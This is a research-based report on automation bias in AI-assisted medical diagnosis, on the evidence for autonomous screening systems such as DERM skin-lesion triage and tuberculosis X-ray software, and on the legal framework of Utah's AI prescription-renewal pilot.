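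The AI's false alarms did no such damage. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it, possibly because the AI gave each mark a score and a low score reassured readers about something that had worried them. In one normal case where the highest score was 35%, six readers raised a false alarm without the AI and two did with it.

The study was a small pilot, but it supports the 2023 finding and makes it more specific. It also suggests that when an AI system is delegated the "all clear", a radiologist who double-checks it will probably catch fewer of the cancers it misses than the same radiologist would find reading alone.

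Experience seems to protect reviewers more in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes an experiment with nine readers and 20 scans of the brain's arteries. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings. In a study in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice on mammograms in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

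### Faulty advice from language models

A language model's answer can include reasons and citations, which could make its errors easier to spot or more persuasive.

In a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered recommendations, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

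That average includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that consulting the model was optional and that about 70% of the physicians did so. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with faulty advice than they would have with none.

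Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's natural errors instead. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions, saw CORA's answers and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answers, and could then revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

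The 23 harmful changes were 3% of all 736 decisions, but most of those decisions gave no opportunity for automation bias, because either CORA was right or the physician had started out wrong. In 48 decisions the physician started out right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those (35%) the physician gave up the right answer. The choice of denominator may help explain why published rates vary so much. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, report a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images. Anyone assessing human review needs to know what share of the machine's errors people catch, because the rate of harmful changes across all cases can be low even when people miss many of those errors.

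Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings define the two groups, so some may have found a citation convincing because they had already accepted the answer. Still, asking a reviewer to check the sources is a common safeguard, and here it often failed when a source seemed to support the wrong answer.

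According to the paper's counts, CORA's answers were right in about 87% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer than they did by using their judgment. The questions were multiple-choice and came from public test sets, which suit a language model much better than a patient in a clinic does.

### Radiologists given genuine AI predictions

An experiment full of planted errors shows how people handle errors, but not whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone on ordinary cases. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The paper first circulated in 2023, and the latest version is from August 2026.

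The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They compared the radiologists' estimates with the average judgment of five chest specialists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

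The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, even though it saw only the X-ray. Yet showing radiologists its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, although their estimates moved toward those predictions. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but lowered it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve radiologists' accuracy. Radiologists took about 4% longer with the AI's predictions.

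To work out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same X-ray.

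Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI's score is based on the same shadow and, taken alone, would multiply the odds by four. The radiologist has already counted the shadow, so the odds should stay at 1 to 1. If the radiologist treated the score as new evidence, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. With *b* at 0.5, they would rise to 2 to 1, or 67%, which is still too high. A radiologist can therefore give an AI too little weight in general and still make a worse estimate after seeing its answer.

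### Giving each case wholly to a machine or to a person

If people are bad at combining an AI's prediction with their own judgment, it may be better to rely on just one of the two. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options for each case, which were the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They looked for the option that minimized the combined loss from wrong decisions and radiologist time. Extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner, so a radiologist who reasoned ideally should see the prediction in every case they take. Given how the radiologists actually used the predictions, the best option for most patients was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see its prediction.

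Such a policy has to sort cases before anyone knows the right answers, so it works only if something visible in advance, such as the AI's confidence, predicts where the AI will err. An AI that is usually right when it is confident can keep those cases and pass on the rest, but if it is often confidently wrong, those errors reach patients without human review. Because the experiment used Stanford patients, it can't show how well an AI's confidence would predict its errors at a hospital with a different population or different equipment.

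The Spanish breast screening strategy applies part of this idea. The AI clears low-risk mammograms alone, but radiologists read the rest with its help. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest also testing a version in which radiologists read the rest without AI.

Trials with language models provide some further support for leaving certain tasks to the machine. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials in which physicians used AI to diagnose or manage cases. In two, physicians with AI outperformed physicians with conventional resources, but none clearly showed that physicians with AI outperformed the AI alone. But in a written case, someone has already gathered the facts. In a clinic, a physician may notice that the patient is confused or has left something out, which a test on written cases doesn't measure.

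### Training, workload and interface

The main argument against separating the work of radiologists and AI is that reviewers' mistakes depend on how a hospital trains them and presents the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues accept part of this argument. They calculate that a radiologist with AI would be the best option for many more patients if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

Training alone has not been enough to prevent reviewers' errors so far. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had studied 50 worked examples and passed a comprehension test. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so training may have reduced the errors without eliminating them. In an RSNA press release, Thomas Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them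 feel accountable for their decisions. Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities, and radiologists did worse when those were in the middle of the range. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

Rosbach and colleagues had their pathologists assess half of the images under a time limit. Under the limit, the pathologists did not abandon right answers more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, reports that reviewers are also more likely to defer when an answer is hard to check. These findings probably understate the problem for people who must approve cases all day, including at some health insurers, where critics allege that reviewers sign off rapidly.

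The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers catch AI errors is mixed. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI recommendations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that showing physicians a language model's reasoning did not help them resist its biased answers either.

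In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. A bare diagnosis or a ranked list of five possibilities produced no statistically significant gain.

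When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the bare diagnosis. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' claim that the reasoning helped radiologists notice errors. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making them more willing to accept correct diagnoses. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of diagnoses, radiologists followed its wrong first choice 80% of the time. Physicians are used to such lists, which may have made this one look like a colleague's careful work. The format of the output can therefore affect how well reviewers catch errors, and a format that seems reasonable can make them catch fewer.

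### How an AI flag changes the blame on a radiologist

Reviewers also have to think about what happens if they overrule the machine and turn out to be wrong. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied this with mock jurors. In a study that NEJM AI published in 2025, more than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality and faced a lawsuit, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). One of the two cases involved bleeding in the brain. The researchers randomly varied what 652 participants read about the AI in that case, and Nonalgorithmic and Brown University give the results:

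| What participants read about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI in the case) | 56.3% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and some of its all-clears are wrong (with the rate) | about 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| It flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but an AI flag raised the share of people who sided with the patient by almost 17 percentage points. Telling people about false alarms eliminated that increase. With roughly 130 people per version, the small difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

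In a second study, published in Nature Health in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read a version of the case in which the AI had flagged the bleed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. When the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag, 53% did, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Reading twice takes more time, and the study measured blame, so it doesn't show that a second reading catches more bleeds. It is also unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses an abnormality (AJMC, 2026). Real juries hear experts and deliberate together, but most malpractice cases settle out of court, so hypothetical cases are one of the few ways to study the question.

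These results give radiologists a reason to accept a flag they believe is false, because a jury may punish them if they dismiss it and are wrong. If they accept a false flag, the patient has an unnecessary scan, but the radiologist probably won't be sued. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, warned that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, and everyone pays through higher health care costs.

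Fear of a lawsuit is a weaker incentive when the AI misses an abnormality. Mock jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who missed a bleed along with the AI than on one who had no AI. Radiologists therefore have no added legal reason to search for cancers the AI has missed, although the British mammogram readers were especially bad at finding those.

The pattern extends beyond American jurors and radiology. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. Each participant read one of four versions of the case, in which an AI recommended a standard or nonstandard dose and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale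 from 1 to 7.

Rejecting advice to give the standard dose lowered the rating in all three groups. Because that drop could reflect disapproval of an unusual dose, the effect of the AI's advice is isolated by comparing physicians who gave the same dose. Among US adults, a physician who gave the nonstandard dose scored 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 against its advice. For the standard dose, the scores were 5.45 and 5.03. German physicians, the group from which German courts appoint experts in malpractice cases, also rated a nonstandard dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it.

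Utah's draft law on clinical AI could strengthen this incentive. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft presumes that a clinician who acted on a wrong AI output met the standard of care if the system gave no reasonably noticeable sign of the mistake. To overturn that presumption, the patient's side would have to show that a reasonable provider would have spotted the problem. The draft also states that using or not using AI is not in itself a breach, but a clinician who overrules a correct output would not get the protection given to one who follows a wrong output.

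## Performance records of autonomous screening in routine care

In routine care, unlike in the experiments on human reviewers, nobody knows the right answers in advance. When a screening program's managers remove the person who checks the machine's all clears, they usually also lose their best way to find out how many were wrong.

This problem affects the records of all four kinds of screening discussed below: tuberculosis screening, eye exams for people with diabetes, triage of suspicious skin lesions, and reporting of normal chest X-rays. All four use machine-learning systems that rule out further examination on their own, while people they flag go on to a doctor or a laboratory test.

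### Verification bias

Suppose a machine screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine flags | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Machine clears | 20 | 8,980 | 9,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose 100 of the people screened have the disease and the machine flags 80 of them, so its true sensitivity is 80%. If the clinic gives a definitive test only to the people the machine flags, it finds those 80 cases and has no record of the other 20, so the apparent sensitivity is 100%. If five of the 20 later return with symptoms, and someone connects them to the original screening, the apparent sensitivity falls to 80 out of 85, or 94%, which is still far too high. This error is called **verification bias**, and it arises when the machine's own result determines who gets the definitive test.

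Another common figure is the negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who are healthy. Here it is 99.8%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a clinic that sent all 10,000 people home untested would score 99%.

A program can reduce verification bias by re-examining a random sample of the people it cleared. On average, a sample of 900 from the 9,000 would contain about two ill people, which scales up to the correct total of about 20. But a sample could easily contain none or four by chance, so a small audit gives only a rough estimate.

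Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda for tuberculosis using portable X-ray machines and qXR, software that scores each image from 0 to 1. For most of the study, the researchers asked everyone who scored at least 0.1 for a sputum sample, which a laboratory tested. About 83% of participants scored lower and had no sputum test, so the researchers had to assume how many of them were ill.

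| Score that triggers a sputum test | Share of participants at or above it | Sensitivity if 0.1% of low scorers are ill | Sensitivity if 0.3% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the manufacturer's recommendation) | 5.4% | 79.1% | 65.6% |
| 0.1 | 16.9% | 89.9% | 74.5% |

Changing the assumed rate by two people in every thousand shifts the estimate by more than 13 percentage points because the untested group is so large. The lower assumption is more plausible because it fits data from another Ugandan study that offered the sputum test to everyone, while 0.3% is the estimated rate for the whole country, including people with abnormal X-rays. A program without such outside data would have little basis for choosing between the two assumptions.

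### Setting thresholds for tuberculosis screening

Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infectious agent, according to *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, and many places where it is common have few people trained to read X-rays. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended allowing screening programs to use software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over.

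Each program has to choose the score above which people get a sputum test, because the software's score is not a probability of disease. In Uganda, lowering this threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would find about 11 more of every 100 cases under the more plausible assumption, but roughly three times as many people would need a test. *Beyond overall accuracy* reports that in a large project in the Philippines, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the estimated share of tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Those estimates are rough because most of the people the software cleared had no laboratory test.

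WHO advises programs to decide what sensitivity they need and then use local data to find the threshold that achieves it, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*. Local data matter because the software's accuracy varies. People who have had tuberculosis before or who have chronic lung disease may get high scores without having active tuberculosis. In older people and people with HIV, the disease can look unusual on an X-ray, which affects sensitivity. X-ray equipment and image quality also affect accuracy. To reach about 90% sensitivity, researchers needed a threshold near 0.1 in Uganda and 0.18 in a South African survey. The manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 would have fallen well short of that sensitivity in Uganda.

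A program can also set different thresholds for different people. Sung and colleagues looked for the score at which about 2% of people in each group would test positive. It was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women aged 40 and over, since tuberculosis was rarer in women and older people more often had other lung abnormalities. An older woman scoring 0.8 would therefore go untested while a young man scoring 0.5 would get a test, because her risk would be no higher than his despite her higher score. For the same number of unnecessary tests, the separate thresholds raised estimated sensitivity modestly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, but staff may find them hard to explain to patients.

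Information as simple as whether a person has a cough can also matter. The software read the X-rays without any clinical data, although almost a third of the participants in Uganda had coughed in the previous month. Offering a sputum test to people with symptoms, whatever their score, could catch cases the software missed.

### Eye screening in clinics

Little has been published about autonomous eye screening in US clinics. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites a report from the maker of IDx-DR that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but judging the program would also require knowing how many people took the exam, how many photographs were unreadable, and how many flagged patients saw a specialist. The manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the system's results, which is unusual but makes sense when no physician looks at the photographs.

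*The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a prospective national program in Thailand in which a machine-learning system examined 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists also read the images, so cases the system missed could be counted, but this also means the results come from a program with expert backup.

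*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports worse results from a much smaller project, which covered 343 people at a health center in Moga, India. The AI system found disease that needed a referral in 99 eyes, and the reference reading found it in 109. The system's sensitivity was 78.9%, so it missed about 23 of the 109 eyes, and it flagged about 13 others. A manager who compared only the referral totals would have missed most of these errors. The system detected swelling at the center of the retina in just 9 of 34 eyes.

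The system in Moga also accepted photographs that it should probably have rejected. Human graders could not read the images of 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The AI system rejected only four of these and gave a result for the other 46. Its low rejection rate was a warning sign here, although clinics usually benefit from a low rate because each unreadable image means a repeat photograph or a referral.

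Published accuracy figures often hide the problem of unreadable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 30 studies had left these images out of their results. If a clinic refers everyone whose photographs are unreadable, as the FDA's conditions for IDx-DR allow, patients are safer but specialists see more people who turn out to be healthy.

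Randomized trials have found that immediate results help patients follow through on a referral. A 2026 review, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, attributes such gains to redesigning care around the software, including on-the-spot counseling and help booking an appointment. According to the review, the benefit is likely to be largest where fewer than 30% of patients currently attend. A clinic that buys the software and changes nothing else may therefore see much less improvement.

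### Discharging NHS patients with harmless skin lesions

The most detailed record comes from England, where the National Health Service (NHS) uses DERM, a system made by the London company Skin Analytics. UK dermatology services receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent, for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of the urgent cases turn out to be cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and tests to use.

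After a family doctor makes an urgent referral, a trained staff member photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens. DERM labels it as one of several cancers or precancerous conditions, or as benign. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM chooses the most serious. If DERM labels every lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway without seeing a dermatologist and receives written advice to watch for changes. Otherwise, an NHS dermatologist reviews the images and decides the next step.

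DERM's scope excludes children and many lesions on adults. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) lists as excluded lesions that are wider than 15 millimeters, ulcerated, under a nail, on the palms or soles, or hidden by hair, tattoos or scars. In the company's data, about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway were ineligible, and a person has to assess those.

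DERM has a Class III CE mark, the European certification for the highest-risk medical devices. The company says no other AI has this certification for autonomous use. NICE proposed in draft guidance that the NHS should do more research first. In May 2025 it instead recommended DERM for three years, on condition that the company collects more evidence and hospitals monitor accuracy. NICE updated its evidence plan in March 2026 but left the recommendations unchanged.

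In October 2026, Skin Analytics announced that all 18 NHS trusts (the organizations that run hospitals and other services) in South East England would start using DERM that autumn, in addition to 25 trusts that already had it. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's totals so far as over 250,000 patients and over 25,000 cancers detected.

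### How many skin cancers DERM misses

NICE's assessment includes two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists:

| | Sensitivity: DERM | Sensitivity: dermatologists | Specificity: DERM | Specificity: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists used images | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists saw patients in person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The differences in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but neither study formally tested whether the two are equivalent. The difference in specificity in the second study is much clearer. Dermatologists who could examine the patient recognized far more of the harmless lesions.

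In the main independent review, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) pooled data that the company had supplied and estimated a sensitivity of 96.1%. They judged all the accuracy studies to be at high risk of selection bias, because those that reported a figure had excluded roughly 16% to 27% of otherwise eligible participants. They report that if DERM worked alone, about half of patients would avoid a dermatologist's assessment and around 1% would go home with a cancer. Most of those cancers would be basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread.

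*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, provides the newest figures, covering 150,854 patients between December 2023 and November 2025. All six authors work for Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM. Sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1% depending on the type of lesion. The negative predictive value was 99.5%, so about five in every 1,000 lesions that DERM cleared were cancer. For comparison, if 6% of referrals are cancer, clearing every patient would be right 94% of the time. At the company's overall sensitivity of about 98%, DERM alone would have missed roughly 200 of the 9,643 confirmed cancers of the three main types in the data.

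To avoid verification bias, the company included only lesions that a dermatologist had also reviewed. This makes the figures more credible, but even the newest data come from DERM used with human review. When a trust drops that review, errors become much harder to count. About 22% of the lesions had no confirmed outcome.

Missing outcomes have distorted results before. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, found no cancers among 1,783 patients whom an updated version of DERM had marked for discharge at two trusts, and concluded that hospitals could safely stop reviewing such cases. In a commentary under the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) pointed out that the share of patients with a recorded cancer had fallen between the earlier and later phases of the study, from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. The software update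 could not have changed how many patients had cancer, and Anderson and colleagues suspected that many patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers closed the dataset. In a published *Response*, the original team conceded that the criticism was partly correct but argued that it did not substantially undermine the findings.

### The second read

The dermatologist's review of DERM's proposed discharges, which the NHS calls a second read, is a form of prior review. *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)*, produced for the UK health department by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group, reports that second readers overturned 36% of the proposed discharges, or 754 cases. Hospital dermatologists then discharged 307 of those patients anyway. Seven of the 754 had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas.

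Second readers overturned about 108 decisions for every cancer they found, and without them about one in 300 of DERM's discharges would have been a known missed cancer. Reviewers in the radiology experiments accepted too many of the machine's errors, but these dermatologists were very cautious, perhaps because their whole task was to look for missed cancers. The count of seven cancers is a minimum, because few of the patients cleared by both DERM and the reader would have had a biopsy. None of those patients returned with a cancer within six months, but a slow-growing cancer could take longer to cause concern.

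Whether one cancer in 300 justifies the review depends on what else the dermatologists could do with their time. Skin Analytics charges an extra £17 for a second read by its own dermatologist. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that dropping the review would save a trust with 10,000 urgent referrals about 900 dermatologist appointments. But Walton and colleagues found very substantial resistance to removing it, especially among clinicians. Some patients told researchers that a professional's review reassured them.

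NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* asks trusts to obtain each patient's consent, and to consider starting with a second read and moving to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". It does not specify how many cases a trust should check or what error rate is acceptable. Thomas and colleagues had suggested a more concrete test, requiring DERM to meet its sensitivity targets for at least six months at two or more sites. Because trusts can move to autonomous use at different times, the number of trusts that use DERM does not show how many have delegated discharge to it.

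The effect on waiting times has been disappointing so far. Carson, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, analyzed public data from 24 NHS trusts that had introduced AI triage of skin lesions. They found no consistent improvement in the share of patients with suspected cancer who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis, as some trusts did better and others did worse. By contrast, the company's modeling for South East England predicts that DERM will free 13,500 consultant hours a year. Both could be true if hospitals use the time for other patients, or if the delay comes from a later step such as a biopsy. But the independent data are a reason not to assume that saved hours mean faster diagnoses.

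### Evidence on darker skin

Less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK are in Black and Asian people, so even a large program collects few such cases. In Thomas and colleagues' data, only 94 lesions with a final diagnosis came from people in the two darkest of six standard skin types. One was a common skin cancer and two were precancerous or very early lesions. DERM referred all three, but three cases are too few to estimate reliably how often it would miss a cancer. It cleared 44% of the benign lesions in this group. That figure combines both versions of DERM, while the updated version alone cleared 70% to 73% of benign lesions across all patients.

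NICE and NHS England want a clinician to review DERM's assessment of anyone with black or brown skin. Skin Analytics says its platform can automatically send patients in the two darkest skin-tone groups to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them. It says this affects about 2% to 4% of patients.

This safeguard works only if staff record the patient's skin type. In Birmingham, skin type was missing for 63% of lesions in the first phase of Thomas and colleagues' study and 35% in the second. A program that relies on this safeguard should require human review when skin type is missing. NICE's clinical experts recommended that studies measure skin color with an instrument instead of relying on the standard categories.

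The inequality remains even with a person in the process. The company told NICE that clinicians are also less accurate on darker skin and more often put Black and Asian patients on the slower, non-urgent waiting list. DERM can't assess the palms, soles or nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. These patients, whose all clears have the least evidence behind them, are therefore more likely to need the ordinary route to a dermatologist.

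### Chest X-ray reports and performance drift

Oxipit's ChestLink is certified in Europe to report chest X-rays with no abnormality, but its public record is much weaker than DERM's. Nash and colleagues, who reviewed autonomous X-ray reporting in April 2026, cite the certification but don't give the share of X-rays that ChestLink clears in routine use or the errors that audits have found. Without them, a hospital can't estimate how much time ChestLink would save or how many abnormalities it would miss. Retrospective tests, such as the Danish study in which an AI tool cleared about 8% of all X-rays, can only partly replace those figures, because radiologists had already reported the images.

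Radiology departments normally find mistakes by comparing one reader's report with another's. Nash and colleagues note that this check disappears when no radiologist reads the images the AI has cleared, and suggest that radiologists read a random sample of them. The sample would need to be large, since important abnormalities should be rare among the cleared images. Nash and colleagues doubt that reports of harm could replace this sampling, because staff seldom report problems with medical devices.

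Audits also have to continue after a successful start, because accuracy can change. **Performance drift** is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or diagnostic standards change. It can happen even when the software stays the same, as DERM's does between updates. At one or possibly both of the trusts in Thomas and colleagues' study, staff photographed some lesions with an unapproved lens, and a routine audit revealed this. The algorithm had not changed, but it was receiving images it was not approved to assess.

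Nash and colleagues warn that removing the normal X-rays could make radiologists less confident about calling an image normal, because they would see mostly abnormal ones, and that trainees need normal cases to learn from. They suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into radiologists' work, which could also serve as an audit.

A software update can suddenly change a system's performance. When Skin Analytics updated DERM in 2022, the share of assessed patients in Birmingham whom it marked for discharge rose from 27% to 41%. Thomas and colleagues found no cancers among the additional discharges, although some outcomes were missing. But among all lesions that needed a referral, including precancerous and atypical ones, the share that DERM labeled benign rose from 6.6% to 12.6% in Birmingham and from 5.1% to 10.5% in West Suffolk. A service that counted only missed cancers would have recorded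 an improvement and overlooked the near doubling in other missed referrals.

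## Rules of the Utah prescription renewal pilot

Utah's contract with Doctronic, the company whose AI system renews prescriptions, sets a schedule for withdrawing physician review, whereas NHS England leaves each hospital trust to decide when dermatologists can stop double-checking DERM's discharges. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed the contract on October 23 and 24, 2025. The pilot began that December, at $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

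The contract runs for 12 months, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to 12 more months. Clinicians were still authorizing every request in early November 2026, after the first term had ended, so the state presumably granted the extension.

When a prescription runs out of refills, the patient normally needs a clinician to renew it. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew drugs for chronic conditions without any contact with the patient, and that software could do this instead. Its system is based on generative AI, but fixed rules limit which drugs it can renew.

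### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the regulatory sandbox in 2024. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, said the sandbox is for products that lack a "good regulatory pathway" because Utah law either forbids them or is unclear. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions.

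Without a waiver, a company that let software authorize renewals would risk enforcement action for unlicensed practice. The Division of Professional Licensing has promised not to take such action against two parties:

- **Doctronic**, for using its AI to renew prescriptions and for departing from some telehealth rules. For example, the AI system doesn't have to create a medical record and make it available to the patient.
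- **Clinicians who work for Doctronic**, for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handles. This protection does not cover a clinician who deals directly with the patient or with another health care provider.

A renewal could therefore carry a licensed clinician's name even though no clinician had looked at the case. The contract also requires Doctronic to label these renewals as coming from an AI system, which matters because a pharmacist might reasonably take the name as evidence of review.

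The waiver applies only while Doctronic follows the contract, and it doesn't cover the company's other services, such as video visits with physicians. Only the Division gave up any powers, so patients, third parties and the rest of the state government can still seek any legal remedy against Doctronic.

Doctronic's terms of service could make it harder for patients to recover damages. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services create a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, the cap would be $200 unless a patient paid for more than 50 renewals in six months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals in the pilot.

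Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The insurance makes it more likely that the company could pay a claim, but it doesn't settle whether the company owes patients what a physician would owe them. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said courts had not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

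### The FDA's position

A state can't waive federal law, and the contract makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs. The FDA regulates medical devices, including some software, while states regulate the practice of medicine. Utah and Doctronic treat AI renewals as the practice of medicine.

The FDA has neither authorized the system nor tried to stop the pilot. In January 2026 it declined to comment and told Politico that the issue was outside its purview, Becker's Hospital Review reported. In July a spokesperson said that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

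Some academics think the pilot does fall under federal law. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026), a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that software used this way is a device under FDA guidance. He adds that a bill pending in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that current law is at best unsettled. Gerke, Parikh and Cohen note that federal law requires a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug", and they raise the possibility of "misbranding", which can carry civil or criminal penalties. The University of Illinois College of Law summarizes their article in *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*.

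The FDA could still intervene. Its former chief counsel, Lowell Schiller, told Politico that it might defer to the states, as it has on medical marijuana, or eventually require Doctronic to comply. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate generative AI in patient care (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

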